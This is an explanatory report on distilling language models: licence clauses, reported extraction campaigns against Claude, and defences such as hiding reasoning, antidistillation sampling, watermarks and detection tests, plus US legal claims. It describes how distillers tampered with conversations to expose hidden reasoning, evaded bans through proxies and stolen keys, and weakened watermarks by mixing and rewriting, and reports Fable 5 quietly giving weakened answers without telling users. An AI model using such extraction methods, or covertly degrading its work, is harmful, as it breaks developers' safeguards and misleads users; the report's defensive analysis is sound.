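| Safety test before release | Only if it covers modified versions | Larkspur, if it knows a new version exists |
| Tansy must pass on Larkspur's ban on surveillance | Yes, if Tansy put the ban in the sale contract | Corvane's staff, or a journalist with the police contract |
| No transfer without Larkspur's consent | It reaches the sale, before the new use begins | Larkspur, when it hears of the sale |
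| Yearly audit of Tansy | No, but it would reveal the sale | Larkspur's auditor |

The transfer clause gives Larkspur its best chance, because the sale of a business is often public and happens before the misuse. Larkspur could refuse consent or make Corvane sign the same restrictions first. If Larkspur finds out only after the sale, it can sue Tansy for breaking the clause but may have no contract claim against Corvane.

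If Corvane instead buys the whole of Tansy, Tansy still holds the licence, so a ban on transfers may not apply unless it also covers a change of owner. But Tansy remains bound by the purpose clause, so using Wren for surveillance would break the licence. Larkspur therefore needs a clause that covers both kinds of sale.

Larkspur couldn't verify that Corvane had deleted Wren. At 4 bits per parameter, Wren takes up about 1.5 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. Apple's 20-billion-parameter model is much larger, but Simon found that its main file on a Mac is only 4.95 gigabytes. An auditor could search the servers that Corvane disclosed and collect a signed statement from its managers, but couldn't rule out a copy on a backup drive. If Corvane had also bought the saved answers from Heron, it could delete Wren and train a replacement. A deletion clause should therefore cover the training data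 as well as the student.

Larkspur could have made withdrawal enforceable by requiring Wren to run only on encrypted hardware with a key that expires. But customers would dislike an assistant that stopped working on a long trip without a signal, so Tansy would probably have refused.

### When the licensee is a government

Suppose Larkspur gives a health ministry the same kind of permission, and the ministry distils Heron into a translator for rural clinics. The interior ministry later asks for a copy and adapts it to monitor private messages. There is no sale to announce, and if the licence names "the government" as the licensee, sharing the copy may not even count as a transfer. Larkspur should therefore name the health ministry as the licensee and require consent before another agency receives the distilled model.

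The purpose clause would still forbid the new use, unless the licence also had an "any lawful use" clause that overrode it. Officials, an inspector general or a parliamentary committee would be most likely to notice, but secrecy rules might keep them from telling Larkspur. If the government said it had deleted the translator, Larkspur would have to take its word, and the law might require the government to keep a copy in its archives.

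## Can a developer prevent distillation it has not licensed?

A company that distils a model without permission has signed no licence with the developer, though it may have accepted the terms of service under a false name. The developer can't rely on the company to respect limits on purpose or size, or to delete anything, so it has to stop the company from collecting enough useful outputs to distil the model. The developer can do this only while it hosts the model or controls the software that runs it. A ministry with an unprotected copy of Heron could collect as many outputs as it liked.

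### The reported campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven laboratories, including one by Alibaba that Anthropic called the largest it had measured.

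| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
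| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count | |

The totals are a poor guide to intensity because they cover such different periods. DeepSeek's total is only about a twelfth of Alibaba's, but its traffic averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, roughly half of Alibaba's 1.6 million.

Not every exchange becomes a new training example. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own models' work. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Zhipu mostly used Claude to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

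The figure for Alibaba also grew over the summer. Kundu reports in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* that Anthropic sent a letter to two US senators on 10 June alleging 28.8 million exchanges, or about 640,000 a day, between 22 April and 5 June. The campaign may have sped up after that, or Anthropic may have found traffic it had missed.

The closest thing to outside confirmation is a joint advisory that three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published in September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. StepFun isn't on Anthropic's list, which also includes Xiaomi and SenseTime. The agencies say the companies also targeted GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that the Chinese government was probably aware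 of it.

Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek distilled a list of US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. R1 came out in early 2025, as the advisory notes. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which is open-weight, so Moonshot could have downloaded it. These problems don't mean that the campaigns didn't happen, but they are a reason for caution about claims that a particular model was trained on another's outputs.

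In a memo to a congressional committee on 12 February, OpenAI similarly accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on US laboratories' work, according to TechInformed. OpenAI also alleged that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs automatically and used third-party services to get round access restrictions, according to Just Security.

OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also supports export controls on chips and cites the campaigns as an argument for them. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. Those records are private, so outsiders can't check the attributions or the counts.

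DeepSeek has denied an earlier version of the charge. Its researchers told the reviewers of their 2025 paper in *Nature* that they had not trained R1 on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though they had trained its base model on web pages that might contain AI-generated text. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's latest accusations in October, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

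### How much does distillation explain?

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development. They also say DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek obtained by distillation.

Experiments by Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, suggest a smaller role for distillation. They trained models on the same mathematics questions by distillation, by reinforcement learning, or by both. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each problem many times, and training favours the attempts that reach the right answer. Reinforcement learning beat distillation in almost every case, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either alone.

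On this evidence, distillation gives a laboratory a better starting point, but much of the final ability comes from training the laboratory must do itself. Anthropic partly agrees, since it says that distilling at scale requires advanced chips. But the researchers could test the combination only on models of up to three billion parameters, and nobody outside the accused companies knows how they train their largest models. The public evidence therefore doesn't justify calling distillation a "critical core", though "valuable shortcut" seems well supported. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

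### Keeping distillers out

Identity checks and regional limits are the most direct defence. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. In February it tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which distillers had exploited most. It can require users it suspects to prove who they are, and it bans those who fail.

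Distillers get round this by buying access from proxy services, which resell US models through accounts opened with false identities or stolen cards. Some use access keys stolen from real companies, and checking the account's owner won't catch this because the owner is a genuine customer. Bans work slowly against a large supply of accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

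Per-account rate limits work only if the distiller has few accounts relative to the amount of data it wants to collect. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. If each company spread its traffic evenly, a daily cap of 100 requests per account would have blocked nearly nine-tenths of Alibaba's requests and none of Moonshot's. It would also have interrupted an ordinary programmer whose coding agent calls the model several hundred times in an afternoon.

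The agencies recommend watching for unusual use, such as a new account that immediately reaches its usage limit or a subscription with far more traffic than one person could produce. Developers can also look for accounts that act together. Anthropic noticed DeepSeek's accounts in February because they shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. Tens of thousands of variations on a prompt asking for careful data analysis look suspicious when they come from hundreds of accounts, even if each prompt looks harmless by itself.

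Detection like this can work quickly. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. By October, Anthropic was sometimes banning accounts less than two hours after an operation began, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. But one proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Distillers also spread their traffic over several cloud companies. No single company sees all of it, so the agencies want developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they see.

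A developer has to keep records to find patterns. Anthropic stores prompts and outputs from Fable 5 for up to 30 days to run its new safety classifiers, and for up to two years if it flags a violation, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the model because of this data retention. A government that insists on keeping its prompts private would object too. Without records, the developer would have little chance of noticing if that government distilled the model.

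### Hiding the reasoning and the probabilities

A developer can also give every customer less to copy by withholding token probabilities. The drawbacks are fairly small, though some customers use the probabilities to judge how sure the model is and would lose them too. Suppose Heron gives the next word "valid" a probability of 0.7. A customer who can see the probabilities learns this from one response. A distiller with only the text would have to sample the same position about 320 times to estimate the probability to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. The real handicap is smaller, because a student learns from many similar positions at once.

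Hiding the reasoning trace keeps more valuable material from distillers. Claude returns a summary of its reasoning and an encrypted copy of the full text, which the customer's software sends back on the next turn so that Claude can continue where it left off. Distillers found they could sometimes make Claude reveal the hidden text by tampering with the conversation around it.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the countermeasure, which checks that the encrypted reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if they have changed. The check applies to all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees most distillation abuse among new accounts.

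Honest developers also change earlier parts of a conversation, for example to shorten a long one or give the model a new tool. They now have to rewrite some of their software. Until then, they can drop the encrypted reasoning, but Claude then has to continue without it and may produce many more tokens, which they pay for.

Showing only summaries of a model's reasoning may not do much to prevent distillation. Javaheri and colleagues had a weak model expand summaries into full-length reasoning, which did not have to match what the teacher had written. They first tried this with an open teacher whose real traces they could see. After distillation and reinforcement learning, students trained on the reconstructions improved about as much as students trained on the real traces. The researchers then applied the same approach to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, and concluded that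 a defence probably won't work if it reveals enough to reconstruct approximate reasoning.

### Making answers that teach less

Other defences leave the reasoning visible but change its wording so that a student learns less from it. The best-known method comes from *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). In its simplest form, the developer gives each possible next token w a score:

score(w) = ln p(w) + λ × Δ(w)

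Here p(w) is the teacher's probability for the token, and Δ(w) estimates how much training on that token would raise a student's error. The number λ sets the strength of the defence. The teacher picks each token with probability proportional to e^score, so it writes as usual when λ is zero.

The developer doesn't have the distiller's student, so it uses a small model of its own as a proxy:

1. It measures the proxy's error on some test problems and works out which small change to the weights would raise the error fastest.
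2. It makes a second copy of the proxy with that change, so the copy is slightly worse at the problems.
3. For each possible next token, it compares the two copies. Δ(w) is the worse copy's log-probability minus the ordinary copy's, divided by the size of the change.

Training on a token moves a student towards models that assign the token a high probability. If the worse copy assigns a token a higher probability than the ordinary copy does, training on that token should make the student worse. The method assumes that what harms the proxy will also harm a student the developer has never seen.

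Suppose Heron would continue "The complaint is" with "valid" 70% of the time, "sound" 20% and "fair" 10%. If λ × Δ is −0.6 for "valid", +0.6 for "sound" and zero for "fair", the chances become about 45%, 43% and 12%. The reader hardly notices, because "sound" means much the same as "valid". Now suppose Heron is doing a sum and gives the right digit a 97% chance and a wrong one 3%. If λ × Δ is −0.6 for the right digit and +0.6 for the wrong one, the chance of the wrong digit rises to about 9%. Over ten such steps, Heron's chance of getting every digit right falls from 74% to 38%.

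The original experiments compared the method with making the teacher's choices more random, which also harms both the teacher and its students. When the two teachers were equally accurate, students of the protected teacher did much worse on both test sets than students of the more random one.

Javaheri and colleagues tested whether this damage lasts. They distilled a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters into a student with 0.5 billion, using three strengths of the defence, and then gave the students reinforcement learning:

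| Strength | Teacher's loss of accuracy, relative to normal | Student after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | Almost as good as with an unprotected teacher |
| Mild | 30% | Almost as good as with an unprotected teacher |
| High | 86% | Still worse, because the teacher had become very bad |

At the low and mild strengths, the students also did better than a model trained with reinforcement learning alone, so the protected answers were still worth collecting. A plausible explanation is that the traces still contained many sound steps, and reinforcement learning removed the habits that led to wrong answers. Reinforcement learning might not do this for a task such as drafting a letter, where a program can't easily check the answer. But the loss to customers is already large at the weakest setting, and the researchers doubt that a developer would accept even a 10% loss.

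Later methods try to reduce that drawback. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes rewriting a trace after the model has finished it. The rewriting targets self-talk, such as reminders to wait and check. These passages contain little reasoning, but they are hard for a student model to predict, so they presumably account for a large share of what it learns. The researchers compared the wording and meaning of the original and rewritten traces, consulted human judges, and found that the rewritten traces kept the information readers need.

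*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports a much larger effect on students. After training on its rewritten traces, they scored about 10%, close to random guessing, on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. A version that swapped only 30 tokens per trace had little effect, and the researchers suspect this was because it changed too few tokens. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) returns to adjusting token scores and tries to keep the reasoning fluent, since awkward traces are harder to imitate but less useful to customers.

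Javaheri and colleagues say that all the earlier studies they know of tested student models right after distillation. A student that scores 10% at that point might recover with more training, so these results are hard to rely on until someone trains the students further and tests them again.

A developer could alter answers only for people it suspects of distillation, which is what the three agencies recommend. Ordinary users would then be unaffected unless the developer suspected them by mistake. In June, Anthropic had to apologise after quietly weakening some of Fable 5's answers in a similar way. Punto Informatico's *Fable 5 peggiorava le risposte senza avvisare, Anthropic si scusa* describes this as a measure against distillation, but Anthropic's own announcement referred to "frontier LLM development", and Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power*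 lists distillation separately among the subjects that triggered Fable 5's safeguards.

Whatever the purpose of the hidden changes, researchers complained that they had spent money on a model that didn't do what they expected, according to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. In its apology, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take longer to get right because users can probe them.

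Secrecy is useful because a distiller who knows that an answer is bad will throw it away. The agencies say that the Chinese companies already test what they collect for signs of countermeasures. But an innocent researcher who doesn't know the answer is bad may publish a wrong result. Openly refusing a suspected distiller gives the developer less protection but does less harm when the suspicion is wrong.

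### Anthropic's claimed fall of 90 to 99 per cent

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reported "early evidence" that distillers were extracting around 90 to 99% fewer reasoning tokens from Claude than before.

The figure covers only the extraction of reasoning, which is one part of distillation. It leaves out final answers, which can also train a student, and summaries, which a distiller can expand. It also depends on what Anthropic can detect. *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction* (Abdullahi, 2026) refers to "suspected" extraction. If some distillers had learnt to avoid detection, the measured amount would fall even though they were still collecting reasoning.

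Neither The Straits Times nor The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* gives the dates the comparison covers. When Anthropic made the claim, the rule against altering conversations had applied to new accounts for only six weeks, so distillers had had little time to adapt to it.

Anthropic credits a combination of measures, including restrictions on moving encrypted reasoning between conversations, accounts and models, and a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract that reasoning. It said the system was roughly as robust as its safeguards against bioweapons and wrongly flagged less than 0.1% of legitimate use. If that rate applies to each request, the system could still wrongly block up to 100,000 of every 100 million legitimate requests. Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some of the requests it blocks, which makes repeated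 attempts expensive, but a wrongly blocked customer may also have to pay. The company says it has turned away trillions of tokens' worth of paid traffic.

KultureGeek points out that Anthropic made the measurements itself, on its own platform, and that they don't show whether distillers have gone to other providers. There is some evidence that they have. According to Anthropic's September report, Zhipu tried to distil Fable's skills in hacking and computer security, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another US developer's leading model because its employees thought their safeguards were weaker. The Tribune cites a US government centre's assessment that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 then became the most capable open-weight model in that field. Fable's safeguards may therefore have protected Fable without preventing the result Anthropic feared.

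Even a real fall of this size could leave a distiller with plenty of exchanges. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges had fallen by 90%, about 15 million would remain, nearly as many as Anthropic attributed to all three laboratories in February. A 99% fall would leave 1.5 million, which is probably too few to copy everything Claude can do but more than enough for many narrow skills.

### Transcripts of real customers' work

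A distiller doesn't have to query the model if someone else has saved its answers. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who got them from apps and routing services that stood between users and Claude. It also says MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company, apparently to collect its users' exchanges with Claude and OpenAI's models.

It is hard to stop a service from collecting these transcripts because the requests are genuine. Programmers ask for help with real bugs and use the answers, so their prompts don't follow a template or arrive at coordinated times. Neither the programmers nor the model's developer need know that the service relaying their messages is keeping copies. The service can then sell the same transcript to several laboratories.

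The developer can look for the intermediary, but many legitimate businesses also send thousands of people's requests through one account. Xiaomi reportedly replayed its own users' conversations with its MiMo models to Claude. This would also be difficult to spot, because real users had written the prompts and they were as varied as ordinary traffic.

Anthropic can limit what a laboratory can get from a transcript it buys. On Anthropic's newest models, only the account that created a piece of encrypted reasoning, or a linked account, can use it, so the laboratory can't use an unrelated account to have Claude decode the reasoning. The laboratory still has the question, the visible answer and often a record of the tools Claude used, which may be enough to teach a student model a good deal about programming.

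Better technology can't change the fact that an output useful to a customer is also a training example. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof that a researcher may need for her work and a distiller may want for training. Leaving out steps would make the proof less useful to both. To treat the two people differently, the developer has to know which is which, and it can't know that when the distiller gets the proof from the researcher.

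### Raising the cost

A defence can still be worthwhile if it makes distillation slower and more expensive. Suppose a distiller needs 10 million exchanges with Heron, and each fraudulent account costs $20 to set up. If Larkspur bans each account after 2,000 exchanges, the distiller needs 5,000 accounts, at a cost of $100,000. If Larkspur bans each account after 50 exchanges, the distiller needs 200,000 accounts, at a cost of $4 million. A large laboratory can afford that, but it may struggle to find so many usable identities and payment cards, and the attempt would be easier to notice.

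Delay matters because models become outdated quickly. Chinese models lag the leading US ones by about seven months on average, according to Just Security. If Larkspur's defences delay a distiller by two months, the student will be two months further behind when it comes out, and Larkspur may be selling a better Heron by then. But the distiller will want to copy that one too. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

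Delaying distillation is also useful when a model has a dangerous ability, because it gives others time to prepare. If a new model can find serious flaws in software, a few extra months let companies fix many of them before a copy without safeguards appears. This works only if other developers with similar models protect them about as well, since distillers can choose whichever model is easiest to copy.

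The most effective defence may be to sell to fewer people. Anthropic reported in September that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. Vetting each customer keeps out most false accounts and makes it easier to trace a leak, but the developer loses the customers it doesn't have time to vet.

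## Can a developer prove that a model was distilled from its own, and act on it?

Anthropic's public case against the laboratories it accused of distillation rests mostly on its own account records. These can connect a company to millions of requests, but they don't show what the company did with the answers. To show that the company trained a model on them, the developer has to find traces of its own model in the company's finished one.

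### Watermarks that pass into a student

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that only someone with a secret key can detect. When a model could equally well write "overcast" or "grey", it normally picks one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that in newer Claude models the choice depends instead on the key and the few preceding words. Someone with the key can then check whether the word choices in a long passage fit it.

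A student model trained on watermarked text picks up a faint version of the watermark, which *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) called radioactivity. The same study found that without a watermark, traces of the teacher model's text were hard to detect in the most realistic cases.

The test is easiest to follow with an older kind of watermark. Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer, builds one into Heron. Before each token, the key and the preceding tokens pick out a quarter of the vocabulary as the marked set, and Heron slightly favours tokens in that set. The set changes at every position. Larkspur suspects that a rival trained its model, Finch, on Heron's answers, so it collects 1,000 tokens of Finch's writing and counts the marked ones:

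- If Finch learned nothing from Heron, each token has a one-in-four chance of being marked, so Larkspur should find about 250.
- The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 13.7.
- Larkspur finds 290, which is 40 more than expected, or about 2.9 standard deviations.

An unrelated model would score this high about once in 500 tests. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey et al., 2026) uses a more cautious formula that gives an upper limit on this probability: p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²). Here n is the number of tokens, g is the share the tester found to be marked, and γ is the share expected by chance. For Finch, it gives exp(−3.2), or about 4%. Larkspur should therefore collect more text. If 29% of 10,000 tokens were marked, even the cautious formula would give a probability below one in 70 trillion.

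### What a positive result proves

"Once in 500 tests" is how often an unrelated model would score this high, not the chance that Finch is innocent. If Larkspur tested 500 unrelated models, it should expect one of them to score this high. It should therefore name its suspect, the key and the amount of text before it looks at the results.

The calculation also assumes that the tokens are independent, but models repeat passages. *ByteMark* (2026) checked a similar test on text written by people. A threshold of two standard deviations should wrongly flag 2.28% of texts, but it flagged 5.1% of the Chinese texts when the researchers counted each repeated passage as new evidence.

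A sound result shows that Finch's writing depends on Larkspur's key. Distillation through false accounts would explain this, but so would several other things:

- Finch's owner may be forwarding requests to Heron, as Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek did with Claude. The text would then be Heron's own.
- Finch may have learned from web pages that people wrote with Heron's help.
- It may have learned from another student of Heron.
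- Someone may have stolen the key or learned to imitate the pattern.

The watermark also cannot show which account supplied the text. Anthropic says its watermark carries no information about the user, which protects customers' privacy but means the company must rely on its logs to show who took what.

Claude's watermark, which Anthropic adopted to comply with the EU's AI Act, has other weaknesses as evidence of distillation. The pattern is weaker in code and factual text, where the model has fewer free choices, and code is one of the things distillers want most. Anthropic also announced the watermark only in August 2026, after most of the exchanges it had counted. The US agencies allege that Moonshot used data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, while Moonshot credits the model's gains to changes in its architecture and denies that they came from distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on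 overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Fable 5 came out before the watermark, which therefore probably can't settle that dispute.

### Mixing, rewriting and retraining

A distiller can weaken the signal by mixing in other data. If only a quarter of Finch's training answers came from Heron, the excess of marked tokens would shrink in proportion, from four percentage points to one. Larkspur would then find about 260 marked tokens in 1,000, which could easily occur by chance. It would need about 16,000 tokens to reach 2.9 standard deviations again.

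Rewriting a model's output directly disrupts the watermark's pattern. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove its watermark completely, but replacing every word will. A distiller that uses a weaker model to reconstruct hidden reasoning, as Javaheri and colleagues did, replaces much of the wording in the process.

The largest recent experiment comes from Meta. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, distilled a watermarked teacher into 1,200 students of up to 8.2 billion parameters, using mathematical reasoning. Their test needs only the suspect's text:

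1. The tester collects about a million tokens from the suspect, and has the teacher write similar text under the real key and 999 decoy keys.
2. For each body of text, the tester calculates how a small neutral model's weights would have to change to make that text more likely.
3. The tester removes the part of each change that unwatermarked models also produce when they do mathematics.
4. If what remains for the suspect resembles the real key's change more than any decoy's, an unrelated model would have only a 1-in-1,000 chance of the same result.

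The table shows the share of student models that this test and an older one caught. Both shares depend on how many preceding tokens the watermark uses and how many false alarms the tester accepts.

| False-positive rate | New test, one token | New test, three tokens | Older test, one token | Older test, three tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 80% | 71% | 20% |
| 1% | 86% | 65% | 52% | 7% |
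| 0.1% | 79% | 45% | 29% | 1.3% |

A test that misses half of students can still be useful, since a developer needs only one strong case. But these students were trained almost entirely on watermarked text. In the three-token version, at a 1% false-positive rate, the test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training examples came from the watermarked teacher, and it detected more than 90% of students once the share reached 75%. A large laboratory that combines several teachers with its own data could easily stay below 10%.

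The tester also has to guess which skill the distiller wanted to copy, because students distilled on mathematics showed almost no trace of the mark when the researchers tested them on code. The mark was still detectable after reinforcement learning, but further ordinary training on general reasoning nearly erased it from the students' text.

It survived in the weights, though. In the one-token version, a test with access to those students' weights still caught 82% of them at a 1% false-positive rate. The researchers call this an idealised case because the test used the distiller's own training examples. A developer might have some of those examples if it kept logs of the accounts it suspected. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) had reported strong detection (p = 0.00001) with no more than 5% of the training data watermarked, and access to the weights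 may explain much of the difference. A distiller that publishes its student's weights therefore gives the teacher's developer better evidence.

### Fingerprints planted for the student

A developer can also choose a pattern that student models will learn easily. Xu and colleagues do this with a small proxy model. The older watermark gives every marked token the same boost, even if the token is very unlikely in context. Their version gives each token a boost of q × (m − L), where q is the proxy's probability for the token, m is 1 if the token is marked and 0 if it isn't, and L is the total probability of all marked tokens.

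Suppose the proxy would follow "The complaint is" with "valid" 70% of the time, "sound" 20% and "fair" 10%, and only "sound" is marked. L is then 0.2, so "sound" gets a boost of 0.2 × 0.8, or +0.16, while "valid" gets −0.14 and "fair" −0.02. A marked but absurd word such as "purple" would get almost no boost, so the teacher's few distortions fall on words that it might have written anyway and that the student is likely to copy.

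When both methods left the teacher equally accurate on school arithmetic, the new fingerprint gave a p-value of 0.01 and the older one 0.09. That is a clear improvement, but a result this strong would still occur by chance about one time in a hundred, which is weak evidence for accusing a company of fraud.

A distiller that uses the teacher only as a judge, as DeepSeek allegedly did with Claude, never trains on the teacher's text, so a mark in that text would not reach the student. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) puts the mark in the teacher's scores instead, so that the student learns a recognisable form of answer and way of solving problems. The mark remained detectable after further training, although deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it.

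### Comparing behaviour

Without any watermark, a developer can still check whether a suspect model has moved towards its own. The main study, *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026; one co-author works at OpenAI), compares the suspect with an earlier version of itself. It scores a possible teacher's text by the average negative log-probability per token under each version, so a lower score means that version gives the text a higher probability. If text from the developer's model, Heron, scores 1.3 under the old version of the suspect, Finch, and 0.9 under the new one, Finch has moved 0.4 towards Heron. If the score for a rival model's text fell only from 1.1 to 1.0, Heron is more likely to be the teacher.

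The method picked the true teacher out of four candidates for all 19 students that the researchers had distilled themselves. Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher was harder. With the true teacher among the candidates, the test made a firm finding for 13 of the 19 students. When the researchers removed the true teacher, the test made no false identifications if they had set its threshold using that teacher's other students. If they had set it without any of those students, the test wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases.

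Those odds are weak grounds for an accusation. The method also needs the suspect model's token probabilities, and it failed completely when the researchers had only the teacher's final answers, without its reasoning. Anthropic has Claude's full reasoning and could run such a test, but an outside expert would need Anthropic to share that reasoning.

For DeepSeek's R1, the method ranked OpenAI's o1 and an early version of Alibaba's QwQ near the top of the possible teachers. Rawat and colleagues call such results preliminary, partly because today's models have been trained so heavily on one another's outputs that one may resemble another without having been distilled from it directly.

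Other researchers are trying to make these comparisons more reliable. *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) calibrates its test on two sets of comparison models, one distilled from the teacher and one trained independently. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) looks for the examples a distiller used. On one dataset, it ranked a used example above an unused one 85.5% of the time, while older methods did no better than guessing. A reliable version could connect a student to specific exchanges in the developer's logs, which would be much more persuasive than a general resemblance.

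### Four legal claims

Proof that a student learned from Heron doesn't by itself make the student unlawful. In the United States, Larkspur would have four main claims to consider:

| Claim | What Larkspur must show | Does it reach someone who only bought transcripts? |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of terms | The distiller agreed to terms forbidding this use, broke them and caused a loss | Not normally, though a buyer who knowingly induced the seller's breach may be liable |
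| Copyright in outputs | Larkspur owns a copyright in the text, and the distiller copied protected parts of it | Yes, if there is a copyright |
| Trade secrets | The information was valuable because it was secret, Larkspur took reasonable steps to protect it, and someone took it by improper means | Yes, if the buyer knew or should have known how the seller got it |
| Computer access | Someone entered Larkspur's systems without permission or went beyond it, and caused enough loss | Not normally, unless the buyer helped arrange the access |

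No US court appears to have decided any of these claims against someone who distilled a language model. The closest cases involve other kinds of copying.

Breach of contract is the simplest claim when the distiller opened the account itself. The NSA, CISA and FBI say the Chinese companies broke US developers' terms of use. But when a proxy service opened the account, the proxy accepted the terms, and the laboratory behind it may not have. Copyright law can also override a contract claim. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by the social network X against a company that had copied its users' public posts, partly because X was trying to control material it didn't own. A distiller could argue the same about model outputs, since developers' terms commonly give customers whatever rights exist in the outputs.

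Those terms also weaken the copyright claim, because Larkspur may have given away the rights it is suing over. It may never have had them, since US copyright requires a human author, as the D.C. Circuit confirmed in 2025. If a copyright did exist, it would bind even people who never agreed to Larkspur's terms. Ross Intelligence, a legal-search company, trained its product partly on memos that a contractor had prepared from the headnotes of a rival, Westlaw. In 2025 a federal judge in Delaware ruled against Ross on fair use, a defence that permits some copying without consent, and Ross appealed. That case differs from Larkspur's because people wrote the headnotes.

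Trade-secret law seems more likely to protect a model's hidden reasoning than its ordinary answers. Larkspur sells the answers, so they are hardly secret, and US law allows people to work out a secret by studying a product they obtained honestly. A distiller who tampers with conversations to expose encrypted reasoning has a weaker defence. Larkspur could also cite a 2020 appeals court decision that copying a whole insurance database by automated queries might be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* calls it a "novel question" whether systematically extracted outputs count as trade secrets.

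According to Just Security, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law on unauthorised access, may be a more direct fit because the distillers used fraudulent credentials. The case is clearest where they used access keys stolen from real customers. It is less clear where someone opened an account under a false name and paid for it, because the Supreme Court held in 2021 that people don't exceed their access under the Act merely by misusing information they are entitled to obtain. Criminal charges against people in China would also be hard to enforce.

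SenseTime's alleged purchases show how little these claims may cover. If SenseTime bought transcripts from an app whose users had asked Claude genuine questions, it made no agreement with Anthropic and never entered Anthropic's systems. Anthropic would probably have to show that the transcripts contained something secret or that SenseTime had encouraged the seller to break Anthropic's terms.

### "You trained on our work"

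The developers complaining about distillation trained their own models on other people's writing. CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) notes that US AI companies face multiple lawsuits over this from media organisations, artists and other creators. If training on a novel without permission is acceptable, it is hard to see why training on a chatbot's answer isn't.

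Anthropic replies that distillation can be legitimate, but not when competitors use it to acquire powerful capabilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost" of independent development, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*. A novelist could say much the same about a model that writes novels. Developers can also argue that their models do something different from the books they learned from, whereas a distilled model competes directly with the model it learned from. This is a better argument, because US courts consider competition when they judge fair use, but authors who fear competition from AI books can use it too.

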